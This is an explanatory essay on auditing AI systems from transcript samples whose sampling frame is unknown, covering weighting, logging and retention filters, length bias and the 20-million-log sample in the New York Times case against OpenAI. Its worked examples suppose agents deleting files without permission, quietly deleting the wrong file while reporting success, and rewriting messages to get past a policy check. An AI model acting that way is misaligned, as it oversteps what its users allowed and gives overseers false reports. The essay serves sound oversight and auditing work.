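# Auditing AI behavior from transcript samples whose sampling frame is unknown

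## What a sampling frame is and what an audit loses without one

Auditing an AI system from transcripts means drawing conclusions about the system from records of its past behavior. A transcript is the record of one conversation or one agent run, including tool calls and reasoning if the operator logged them. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using software tools such as a browser or a file system. Courts, researchers, journalists and company reviewers rely on transcripts, and they usually see only a small part of what the system produced.

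Suppose an auditor receives 500 agent logs from a company and finds that in 10 of them, or 2%, the agent did something it should not have done, such as deleting files without permission. The auditor could receive the same 500 logs under different selection methods, and each method would support a different conclusion about the system's overall rate. If a computer picked them at random from last month's million runs, 2% is a fair estimate, with a 95% range of roughly 1.1% to 3.6%. If the support desk forwarded 500 runs that customers had complained about, those 10 might be the only bad runs of the month, in which case the true rate would be one in 100,000. If an engineer drew runs at random and then removed the most embarrassing ones, the true rate is probably above 2%, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

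### The basic terms

The target population is the full set of transcripts that the audit's conclusion describes, such as every run of the agent in October. The auditor has to choose it, and a different choice, such as all runs since launch or all runs by paying customers, may give a different answer. The sampling frame is the list or rule that determines which transcripts could have entered the sample. An export of the October log database is a frame. "Whatever users chose to post online" is also a frame, loosely, although nobody can list everything in it.

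Each transcript has an inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the sample. Coverage is the share of the target population that had any chance of being sampled. Prevalence is the share of transcripts in the target population that show the behavior, and it is usually the number people want. Prevalence depends on the sampling unit, which is what the auditor draws and counts: a step, a conversation, a task or a user. The 2% above is a share of runs. If one customer produced all 10 bad runs, a count by users would show one case instead of 10.

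The Office of Management and Budget's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006), which covers surveys by US federal agencies, uses "probabilistic" only for methods that give every member of the target population a known, non-zero chance of selection. This excludes convenience and snowball samples. Under the guidelines, coverage above 95% is desirable, and agencies should evaluate the potential bias when it falls below 85%. Poor coverage biases results when the missing part of the population differs from the rest. The US National Center for Education Statistics' *Statistical Standards* defines coverage error as the difference between a statistic computed on the frame and the same statistic computed on the target population. An auditor who does not know the frame cannot compute a coverage rate.

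### Sampling error and selection bias

Sampling error comes from reading only some of the transcripts in the frame, chosen by chance. It shrinks as the auditor reads more. If 1,000 logs in a random sample of 50,000 are bad, the rate is still 2%, but the 95% range narrows to about 1.9% to 2.1%.

Selection bias arises when a transcript's chance of being included in the sample is related to the behavior under study. Customers complain when an AI deletes files but seldom when it tidies a spreadsheet, so a sample of complaints over-represents deletions whether it holds 500 logs or 50,000. Reading more transcripts removes this bias only if it changes how they are collected, or if the auditor ends up reading nearly all of the AI's transcripts.

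Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the effect on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which users had rated every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then computed averages as if the samples were random. When they labeled 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's score and its presence in the sample was only 0.029. Yet the bias persisted as they labeled more, while the 95% intervals narrowed around the biased averages and contained the true ones far less than 95% of the time.

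The classic case is the 1936 presidential poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which mailed some 10 million straw ballots, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registers, and got about 2.4 million back. The final count, reproduced on the website History Matters, was 1,293,669 for the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point, but the magazine forecast 41% of the vote for Roosevelt, and he got 61%.

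Textbooks mostly attribute the *Literary Digest*'s error to its frame, since people with telephones and cars were better off and supposedly more Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this explanation with a Gallup poll from May 1937 that had asked people how they voted, what they owned and whether they had returned a *Digest* ballot. After reweighting, the data showed that 53.9% of car and telephone owners had backed Roosevelt. If everyone on the mailing list had replied, the magazine would have predicted the right winner. Lusinchi attributes 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error in Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote to the list and 13.7 to nonresponse, because nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned the ballot, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's. In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire had used the same Gallup poll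 and reached roughly the opposite split, with 11 points for the list and 7 for nonresponse.

Neither split deserves much confidence. Lusinchi's rests on 764 people who remembered getting a ballot. Of these, 64% said they had returned it, but the actual return rate was 24%. For people who had not replied, he had to use correction factors taken from those who had. In both analyses, though, a full response would have pointed to Roosevelt, which is enough to reject the simple explanation about telephones.

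A company can draw a perfectly random list of users, ask them to share their chats, and still end up with a badly selected sample, because a chat's probability of inclusion depends on every step between drawing the list and the chat reaching the auditor. A record of correct results is also weak reassurance that a sample was well selected. Chance, Kerr and Palmer note in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* that the magazine had already overstated the Republican share in every state in 1928. Its forecast still named the correct winner because the Republican won comfortably that year.

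### Weighting by the inclusion probability

Unequal chances of inclusion do no harm if the auditor knows them. The standard correction goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Let *N* be the number of transcripts in the target population, let *yᵢ* equal 1 if transcript *i* shows the behavior and 0 if it does not, and let *πᵢ* be its inclusion probability. The estimate of prevalence is

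(1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*), summed over the transcripts in the sample.

The auditor therefore weights each sampled transcript by one over its inclusion probability, so a transcript with a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn counts a hundred times if it is drawn. Averaged over all possible draws, each transcript contributes exactly its own value, so the weighted sum equals the true total on average. Statisticians call this design-based inference because its validity depends on how the auditor drew the sample and not on any theory of when or why agents misbehave. Kawano and colleagues argue that this suits AI evaluation, where the systems and their users keep changing.

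Suppose an agent runs 10,000 times in a month. It only writes text in 9,000 of those runs and uses tools in the other 1,000. The auditor expects more trouble in the tool-using runs and samples them at ten times the rate of the text-only runs.

| Type of run | In the population | Inclusion probability | Read | Bad | Weight | Estimated bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 1 in 100 | 90 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
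| Tool-using | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 190 | 6 | | 150 |

The weighted estimate is 150 bad runs in 10,000, or 1.5%. The raw share is 6 in 190, or 3.2%. It is more than twice as high because tool-using runs make up over half the sample but only a tenth of the population.

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. The single bad run among the ordinary ones represents 100 others and adds one percentage point to the estimate. If the auditor had found no bad runs there, the estimate would have been 0.5%, and if the auditor had found two, it would have been 2.5%.

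If the same 190 logs arrived without their inclusion probabilities, the auditor could still sort them by type and count the six bad ones. But if the month had consisted of 1,000 ordinary runs and 9,000 tool-using ones, the estimated prevalence would be 4.6% instead of 1.5%. The auditor couldn't choose between these estimates from the logs alone, and both assume that the logs were sampled at random within each type. Weighting also can't correct for runs that had no chance of being included, for example because the customer had switched logging off. Those runs are outside the frame, so an estimate that omits them describes a smaller population than the auditor intended.

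*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in use at industrial scale. The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. A classifier scores items for risk, and high-risk or widely seen items get a higher chance of selection. A small constant in the formula keeps that chance above zero for every item in the frame, including items without a score. The estimator then divides each sampled item's contribution by its selection probability, so a change in the classifier tends to make the estimate noisier without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues consider user reports incomplete, since many harms go unreported and some users do not report content that they were looking for. Across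 policies, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports, which suggests that complaints may also be a poor basis for estimating an AI system's failure rate.

### Four kinds of claim

An audit can still support some conclusions when inclusion probabilities are unknown. It may claim that a behavior exists, that it has a certain prevalence, that its prevalence is rising or differs between systems, or that it is absent. A sample that is adequate for one of these claims may be useless for another.

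One authentic transcript can prove that a behavior has occurred. If a log shows the agent deleting a customer's files without permission, the agent has done so at least once, no matter who selected the log or why. This conclusion depends on whether the record is genuine and complete, and whether the auditor has read it correctly. A heavily selected sample, such as a set of complaints, may even be the best place to look for rare behavior, because it concentrates cases that a random sample would mostly miss.

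A claim about prevalence needs a defined target population in which every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled, or an assumption that replaces those known chances. For example, the auditor might assume that customers who complain encounter the behavior as often as those who don't. This may be reasonable, but as Kawano and colleagues stress, the labeled transcripts cannot confirm it, because testing it requires evidence from the unlabeled ones. Support has to come from another source, such as a small random sample or a record of how the complaints desk works.

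A larger sample does not make up for a missing sampling frame. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Microsoft tool for generating and scoring test conversations, warns that more transcripts make the estimate more precise only for the population the test design created. Applying the result to real traffic requires a separate argument connecting the two. Prevalence estimates also depend on accurate labels, and weighting cannot correct labeling errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and a labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all recorded violations are false.

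A biased sample can still show a trend correctly if the bias stays constant. If bad transcripts are always five times as likely as good ones to reach the auditor, the odds of bad to good in the sample are five times too high every month, but the ratio between one month's odds and the next is still right. If the bias changes, the sample can show a trend that didn't happen. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 bad runs a month, and users forward 1% of them in March and 2% in April, after a newspaper story. The auditor receives 10 bad transcripts in March and 20 in April, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

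*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official vaccination counts. The largest, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by a few percentage points in January 2021 and by 17 in mid-May, so it overstated the rise in vaccination as well as the level. In April it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that no single number sums up a survey's fitness for every purpose, and that the measure of data quality used in the comparison does not help to judge whether a survey can track trends. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but the survey's error still grew, and anyone who claims a trend from a selected sample still has to show that the selection stayed the same over time.

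To compare systems, an audit must sample each system's transcripts in the same way and score them by the same standard. Fogliato and colleagues tested for deception in conversation, using 120 transcripts per system. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as judge, the pass rates were 82% for GPT-5.5's own transcripts and 64% for those from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. With Opus 4.7 judging the same transcripts, the rates were 80% for GPT-5.5 and 97% for Opus 4.7, which reversed the ranking.

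The claim that a behavior never occurs is the hardest to support, because a single authentic counterexample disproves it. Even a perfect random sample only puts an upper limit on the behavior's rate. If 500 randomly drawn logs contain no bad run, the true rate could still plausibly be around 0.6%. That limit applies only to runs inside the frame. In a month of a million runs, a frame that covered 95% of them would satisfy the Office of Management and Budget, but the other 50,000 could never reach the auditor. If the behavior occurs mainly among customers who turn logging off, it could be common there and never appear in a sample of any size. When the frame is unknown, finding no bad run in 500 logs shows only that those logs contain none, unless the auditor can give a reason to think that a bad run would have reached the sample.

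## Tracing how the transcripts reached the auditor

When transcripts arrive without a sampling frame, the auditor can often reconstruct much of it by tracing the files back to the requests that a user or a program sent to the model. The auditor finds out who exported the files, which database they came from, and what wrote to that database. At each stage, the auditor records how many transcripts went in, how many came out, and which rule removed the rest.

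Suppose a company bills for a million agent runs in October and hands over 500. The trail might look like this:

| Stage | Runs left | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Billed | 1,000,000 | |
| Logged | 850,000 | Some customers had switched logging off |
| Kept by the logging software | 85,000 | It keeps a random tenth |
| Still stored at export | 80,000 | Users deleted some |
| Complete | 75,000 | An engineer removed unfinished runs |
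| Delivered | 500 | Random draw |

The two random draws reduced precision but not coverage, because every run had a chance of being selected. The other three losses left some runs with no chance of reaching the auditor. Multiplying the 75,000 by ten gives about 750,000 runs that could have reached the auditor, or 75% coverage, which is below the Office of Management and Budget's 85% threshold.

A transcript's inclusion probability is the product of its chances of passing each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. Here that is 1/10 × 500/75,000, or 1 in 1,500, for the covered runs and zero for the others. An auditor can't calculate the product without knowing every factor.

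### Products and accounts

The first filter is the product through which the user reached the model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed what it called a representative sample of conversations, but the sample represented only OpenAI's consumer product. According to a United Nations University summary, the exclusions included business and education accounts, under-18s and logged-out users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), part of a running series on the same subject, covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It omits enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

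According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the first release of that series also left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training, and everything from deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions hardly matter for a study of what people use ChatGPT for, but they could matter a great deal for an audit of harmful behavior, because companies ban accounts for misuse, and those accounts are where a model is most likely to have helped with something it should have refused.

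Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, samples more widely. Its June *Economic Index* report (Anthropic, 2026) draws on chats, on its agent products Cowork and Claude Code, and on direct traffic to its API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to call the model. PPC Land noted of an earlier report in the series that this direct traffic is separate from traffic through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. Where Anthropic linked usage to a survey, it dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions, so that part of the study offers little evidence about newcomers.

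The choice of dates also filters which transcripts reach the auditor. Earlier *Economic Index* reports each used a seven-day sample, while the June report sampled continuously and found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An auditor who receives one week of logs should be cautious about generalizing to the whole year.

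### What the log records

Some runs leave no transcript, and others leave only a partial one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message, gets a person's approval and sends it. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, the auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. Nian and colleagues argue that current tools often miss retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. These gaps tend to make an agent look more obedient than it was.

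They propose separately measuring the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of required details that survive for each recorded action. A log that notes every database call but omits the arguments can score well on the first measure and badly on the second. Neither measure shows whether a missing step never happened or the software failed to record it. They suggest that the log may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase to distinguish these cases.

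Customers can also limit what the developer keeps. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of these logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. Some features, including saved conversations and hosted agents, still store data under this setting. OpenAI's servers may therefore hold a customer's agent runs but not its ordinary requests.

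OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. Staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. An auditor can't get the underlying transcripts from OpenAI, but the customer may have them, because under Zero Data Retention the system works on storage that the customer controls. OpenAI describes its customers as handling financial records, health data and proprietary research, so a sample from OpenAI may underrepresent mistakes in those fields.

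Anthropic also offers zero-retention agreements, but since June 9, 2026 they no longer apply to its most capable models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs of these covered models are stored for 30 days on every platform, while older models keep their previous terms. Logs of a covered model therefore include zero-retention customers who are missing from logs of an older model, so a difference between the two may come from the customers rather than the models. When customers use Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays there, and an export from Anthropic's own servers may miss it.

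### Deletion and retention limits

People probably delete private or embarrassing chats more often than chats about recipes, and they may use temporary chats for such topics. Stored logs may therefore understate bad advice on health, sex or money. How long the remaining transcripts are kept depends on the product. The table draws on OpenAI's API rules and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as they stood in late 2026. Both companies may keep data longer where the law requires it.

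| Traffic | Ordinary retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user or a workspace policy deletes them, then up to 30 days | Copies already separated from the account |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Saving one turns it into a regular chat |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | No prompts or responses in these logs under zero retention |
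| Claude, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years; feedback 5 years; de-identified training data up to 5 years if the user allows it |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years; feedback 5 years; nothing under a zero-retention agreement, except for covered models |
| Claude for Work | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years; feedback 5 years; incognito chats go within 30 days unless flagged |

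The exceptions change the makeup of an archive as it ages. Suppose API customers make 100,000 runs on March 1, of which 500 violate the usage policy, and a classifier flags 300 of those along with 700 harmless ones. On March 20 the database still holds every run, and violations make up 0.5% of them. By May 1 only the 1,000 flagged runs remain, and violations make up 30%, even though the model hasn't changed. Because the classifier is designed to detect policy violations, the old archive will seldom contain an ordinary agent error, such as deleting the wrong file, unless a user sent feedback about it.

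Retention rules change, so the auditor needs the version in force when each transcript was created. A July 2024 version of Anthropic's rules, for example, set a normal limit of 90 days, or ten years for feedback. A court can also suspend deletion, as happened to OpenAI in 2025 in its dispute with the *New York Times*. Attachments may be deleted on a different schedule from the chat. In ChatGPT's enterprise workspaces, some files can expire after 48 hours, which leaves a transcript in which the model summarizes a document that nobody can check.

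### Sampling by logging software

To save money, companies that run agents often store only some of the records of their runs, called traces. tianpan.co's *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* contrasts two ways to choose which traces to keep. In head-based sampling, the software decides at the start of a run, for example by keeping a random 1%. In tail-based sampling, it decides after the run ends, based on the outcome. The essay recommends keeping all runs that end in an error, are unusually expensive, or have a poor quality score, plus 1% to 5% of the rest.

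Head-based sampling draws runs uniformly at the start, so every run has the same chance of selection. An auditor estimating prevalence could hardly improve on such a sample except by making it larger. The essay calls the method biased, which is wrong for estimating prevalence but a fair complaint about debugging, since at a 1% sampling rate a failure has to happen about a hundred times before the engineers can expect to have one example.

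Tail-based sampling distorts raw counts. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs. In 200 of them it ends in an error, and in another 100 it misbehaves quietly, say by deleting the wrong file and reporting success. If the software keeps all the errors and 1% of the other 9,800 runs, the store holds 298 runs. Errors make up 67% of the store but 2% of all runs, while quiet misbehavior makes up about 0.3% of the store but 1% of all runs. An auditor who has the sampling configuration can correct for this by weighting the runs. To an auditor who doesn't, errors will look far more common than they are, and quiet misbehavior will look rarer.

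The correction can fail in two ways. Some systems keep a fixed number of traces for each type of failure, so a failure that happened a million times may look as common as one that happened fifty times. The auditor needs a count of the incoming traces of each type to tell them apart. Software that waits for a run's outcome before deciding whether to keep it must hold the run in memory. One research system waits only about five seconds, while an agent may work for hours. If the wait ends before the run does, the decision can't take later failures into account.

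Automated monitors filter the transcripts further, and the effect depends on the monitors' recall. Sometimes they also determine which transcripts are kept at all. For example, OpenAI reserves the right to keep only the content that its classifiers flag for certain customers with zero retention.

### Redaction, selection and search terms

Processing after export can remove evidence. For the first Signals release, OpenAI removed personal information, cut each message to 5,000 characters and gave the classifier at most the ten preceding messages as context. A classifier with this window can tell whether a message concerns cooking, but it can't detect that the model did something in the thirtieth message that the user had forbidden in the second. Sometimes outsiders never receive the text. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude read a sample of conversations and answer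 fixed questions that outside researchers had written.

Transcripts are also commonly lost when the data is cleaned. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists removing incomplete runs as an ordinary step in preparing a database, and its worked example does this with a single line of code. This makes sense when the goal is to measure how well a model solves a puzzle. In real use, though, a person who sees an agent doing something alarming will probably stop it, so misbehavior may be more common in unfinished runs than in finished ones.

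Anyone who picks transcripts by hand adds a filter that no configuration file describes. The auditor can at least ask for the instructions that person received and a list of the transcripts they passed over.

The auditor applies the last filter. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but when they read the responses, they saw that models also refused in other words and that the wording varied between model generations. A fixed list of terms could therefore make a newer model seem to refuse less often because it phrases refusals differently.

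| Stage | What to ask the log holder | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and account | Which products, plans, dates and cloud platforms does the export cover? | Data dictionary, list of source tables |
| Logging | Which customers or features leave no log? Which fields does the software write? | Retention settings by project, log schema |
| Deletion | How many transcripts had users deleted by the export date? | Reports from the deletion job |
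| Retention | Which rule applied on each date? Was there a legal hold? | Dated policy versions, hold notices |
| Trace sampling | What was the rate, when did it change, and did it depend on the outcome? | Configuration file with its change history |
| Flagging | Did a classifier decide what to store or forward? | Classifier versions, thresholds, alert counts |
| Redaction and cleaning | What did processing cut, and from how many transcripts? | Processing code, counts before and after |
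| Hand selection | Who chose, from which list, on whose instructions? | Written instructions, list of rejected transcripts |
| Search terms | (For the auditor) Which queries, and how many matches? | The auditor's search log |

Documents like these can reveal filters that nobody would think to ask about. OpenAI drew its Signals sample from an internal table that was itself a sample, taken at a rate that varied over time. According to OpenAI's data dictionary, each day's messages carry a weight to correct for this, no weight exceeds 1.5, and the overall effect is minor. An outsider with only the sampled messages could not have discovered any of this.

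### The sampling unit and length bias

In an earlier study, OpenAI's researchers sampled conversations with equal probability and then picked one message from each. For Signals, they sampled messages with equal probability, which gives long conversations more weight. OpenAI acknowledges that the change shifted some of the reported shares. The methodology page still describes the monthly sample as 100,000 conversations, while the data dictionary describes it as 100,000 messages, so an auditor should ask which of the two was sampled with equal probability.

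The effect can be much larger for agents, whose runs vary enormously in length. Suppose an agent has 1,000 sessions in a month:

| | Short sessions | Long sessions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Steps in each | 10 | 1,000 | |
| Steps in total | 9,000 | 100,000 | 109,000 |
| Share of sessions with misbehavior | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Share of all steps | 8.3% | 91.7% | 100% |

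The rate per session is (900 × 0.1% + 100 × 5%) / 1,000 = 0.59%. If the auditor instead draws steps at random and reads the whole session around each one, long sessions are overrepresented, because they are a tenth of all sessions but contain 91.7% of the steps. The expected share of sessions with misbehavior is then 8.3% × 0.1% + 91.7% × 5%, or about 4.6%, which is nearly eight times the rate per session even though every step was equally likely to be drawn.

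The auditor can correct this length bias by weighting each session by one over its number of steps. Out of 1,090 random steps, about 90 fall in short sessions and 1,000 in long ones. Dividing these counts by the session lengths, 10 and 1,000 steps, gives 9 and 1, which restores the true proportion of nine to one and returns the estimate to 0.59%. The correction needs the full length of each session, so it fails if the export has cut long sessions short.

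Searching transcripts for a term favors long sessions, just as drawing steps does. If each step has a 0.1% chance of matching the term by accident, a 10-step session has a 1% chance of appearing in the results and a 1,000-step session has a 63% chance. A snapshot of all the agents running at noon also favors the slow ones.

The right unit depends on the question. A customer deciding whether to start a session needs the share of sessions that are bad, 0.59%. The share of steps that are bad is much smaller, about 1 in 18,500 if each bad session contains one bad step. Sometimes the available data limit the choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analyzed API traffic one tool call at a time because the researchers could not reconstruct how customers' agents combined the calls. They could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. An audit of single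 calls would miss misbehavior made up of several steps that each look harmless.

Users differ as much as sessions do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated chat histories that shares its title with OpenAI's paper, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A quarter of these people had 15 conversations or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more. In a random sample of conversations, someone with 193 would appear about 13 times as often as someone with 15. An auditor who wants to estimate how many people have received a harmful answer therefore has to sample people rather than conversations.

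### Signs of a hidden filter

The log holder's answers may be incomplete or wrong, so the auditor should also look for traces of a filter in the transcripts themselves.

The auditor can start with the transcripts' dates and identifiers. If the system numbers its runs in order, gaps in the numbering show where records are missing, and the auditor should ask about any gaps clustered around a known incident. Many systems assign random identifiers, which don't show gaps, but the dates still help. Chat logs in which weekends look just like weekdays would be odd, since Anthropic found that the two differ. A sudden fall in volume may mean that the sampling rate changed or that older records passed a retention limit.

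Real systems also crash, time out and lose users halfway through a task. If every run in a set ends neatly, a filter has almost certainly removed the incomplete ones. tianpan.co suggests taking the last failure that a user reported and searching the store for similar cases from the seven days before the report. If there are none, the store may be losing important failures, though the reported failure could also be new or rare.

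The mix of lengths and languages in the transcripts can be implausible. If the agent often works for hours but no session exceeds 50 steps, something has truncated or dropped the long sessions. Logs from a product with customers in Brazil and Japan should not be entirely in English. If they are, the cause may be redaction software that handles only English, or the auditor's own search terms.

Mismatched totals are harder to explain away. The auditor can compare the number of logged runs and tokens (the units of text by which developers bill) with invoices and usage dashboards. This may work even for customers with zero retention, because OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as separate from customer content. The auditor can also check whether the totals are consistent with the study's design. The example database that Dubois and colleagues built holds 1,247 complete transcripts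 from 4 models and 15 challenges, after a check that each combination had the same number of samples. Sixty equal groups would give a multiple of 60, and 1,247 isn't one, so some combinations must have been absent or smaller than others. This is harmless in a tutorial, but it would be worth asking about in an audit.

Passing all of these checks rules out only crude filters. Suppose a million runs include 200 bad ones, and someone deletes exactly those. The measured prevalence of bad runs drops to zero, but the total falls by only 0.02%, far less than the usual discrepancy between a log and an invoice, and the distributions of dates, lengths and languages barely change.

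Cryptography closes part of this gap. Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering, from ordinary databases, which anyone with access can edit unnoticed, to digitally signed records that an outsider can verify. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any such protection. A signature can show that nobody altered an entry after the software wrote it, but it can't reveal actions the software never recorded.

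## The 20 million ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

In the copyright lawsuits that the *New York Times* and other news publishers have brought against OpenAI, the two sides have argued since 2025 over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Auditors seldom have to defend their samples in public, but here the court filings show how the sample came about and what happened to it afterwards.

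The *Times* sued in December 2023. It alleged that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT could reproduce articles word for word, which the parties call regurgitation. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper had manipulated its prompts to force the examples in its complaint, and people do not use ChatGPT that way. The publishers needed users' logs to show how often regurgitation happened in ordinary use.

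### How 1.4 billion conversations became 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked for all chat logs related to their content. OpenAI (2025) explained in a later court objection that it could not look these up because it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage, after which only some metadata, such as the creation date, stays searchable. It would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentions the *Times*. The parties therefore agreed to decompress a sample and draw statistical conclusions from it about the rest.

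On May 20, 2025, the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, before settling for 20 million. The size mattered because both sides expected relevant chats to be rare. In July the publishers and their expert put the share at between 0.001% and 0.006%, which gives these expected numbers:

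| Size of sample | Relevant chats at 0.001% | Relevant chats at 0.006% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 84,000 |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| 20 million | 200 | 1,200 |

Spread evenly over 24 months, 200 relevant chats would be about eight a month. The full 200 might be enough to estimate an overall rate, but not to compare one version of ChatGPT with the next.

In August the publishers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, picked from metadata that OpenAI had provided months earlier. The publishers chose without seeing any text, so they could not favor incriminating chats. OpenAI could not favor harmless ones because it did not choose the sample. To calculate inclusion probabilities, an auditor would also need to know the publishers' selection rule. For example, an equal number of chats from each month would over-represent the early months, because ChatGPT's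 traffic grew steeply in those two years.

The frame also left out much of what ChatGPT and its underlying models had produced. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, say that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs, disclaimed control over enterprise customers' logs, and deleted billions of consumer chats that users had either removed or held in temporary mode. The public copy of the motion redacts the share of all conversations that OpenAI deleted. A rate calculated from the sample therefore describes only retained consumer chats.

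The publishers now dispute the reason for sampling. An OpenAI witness declared in May 2025 that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers allege that OpenAI had already built search tools for an internal project called Giraffe and had collected 78 million conversations, with identifying details removed, by June 2023. If they are right, a search could have covered far more than 20 million chats.

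### Testing whether deleted chats differ

At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence, described a hypothetical user who gets around the *Times*'s paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and has the chats deleted. If many users do this, the retained logs understate how often people use ChatGPT to get around the paywall. On May 13, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on.

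OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of other conversations. In a second order three days later, Wang (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was assuming the deleted chats did not differ materially from the retained ones, and she asked the parties for a way to test this. In June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), District Judge Sidney Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

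OpenAI's *[Proposed] Order re* (2025) set out a test in which OpenAI would draw two simple random samples of 5 million rows each, a size it took from a formula used in another copyright case, *Concord v. Anthropic*. Both would come from chats by US users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans between April 14 and May 14, 2025. The "test" sample would come from all of these chats, and the "control" sample only from those that were neither temporary nor deleted by the user. OpenAI would search the users' prompts for the publishers' names and web domains and for the word "paywall", then give the publishers' lawyers the number of hits for each term. If the publishers found no material difference between the samples, the preservation order would end.

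The weakness of this design is that most of the test sample consists of the same kind of chats as the control sample. Let *d* be the share of all rows that were deleted or temporary, *p₁* the hit rate among those rows, and *p₀* the hit rate among the rest. The expected difference between the two samples' hit rates is

*d* × (*p₁* − *p₀*).

Suppose *d* is 10%, and a search term matches 2 in 10,000 deleted or temporary rows but 1 in 10,000 of the others. The next table shows results for OpenAI's design and for a direct comparison, again with 5 million rows in each sample. A standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance.

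| Comparison | Expected hits | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows with kept rows | 550 and 500 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Deleted or temporary rows with kept rows | 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 13 |

At the usual 5% significance level, the first comparison would miss the doubled hit rate about two-thirds of the time, while the second would almost always detect it. OpenAI already had to identify the deleted and temporary rows to keep them out of the control sample, so it could have drawn 5 million of them instead.

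The diluted comparison estimates how much the overall rate changes when deleted chats are missing. In this example, the rate falls from 0.011% to 0.010%, and someone who only wants the overall rate could accept that difference. But the comparison is a poor way to answer Judge Wang's question about whether people who delete their chats behave differently.

The keyword search is also limited because it covers only prompts. A user who pastes in the opening of an article and asks for the rest may not trigger a hit, while one who asks for help with the *New York Times* crossword would. Comparing hit rates therefore wouldn't prove whether rates of copying are equal.

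The dates are also a problem, because the test's month of data begins more than four months after the period the publishers had requested logs from, and over 15 months after the *Times* sued. If a user deleted incriminating chats on hearing of the lawsuit in December 2023, a sample from 2025 could not reveal the deletion.

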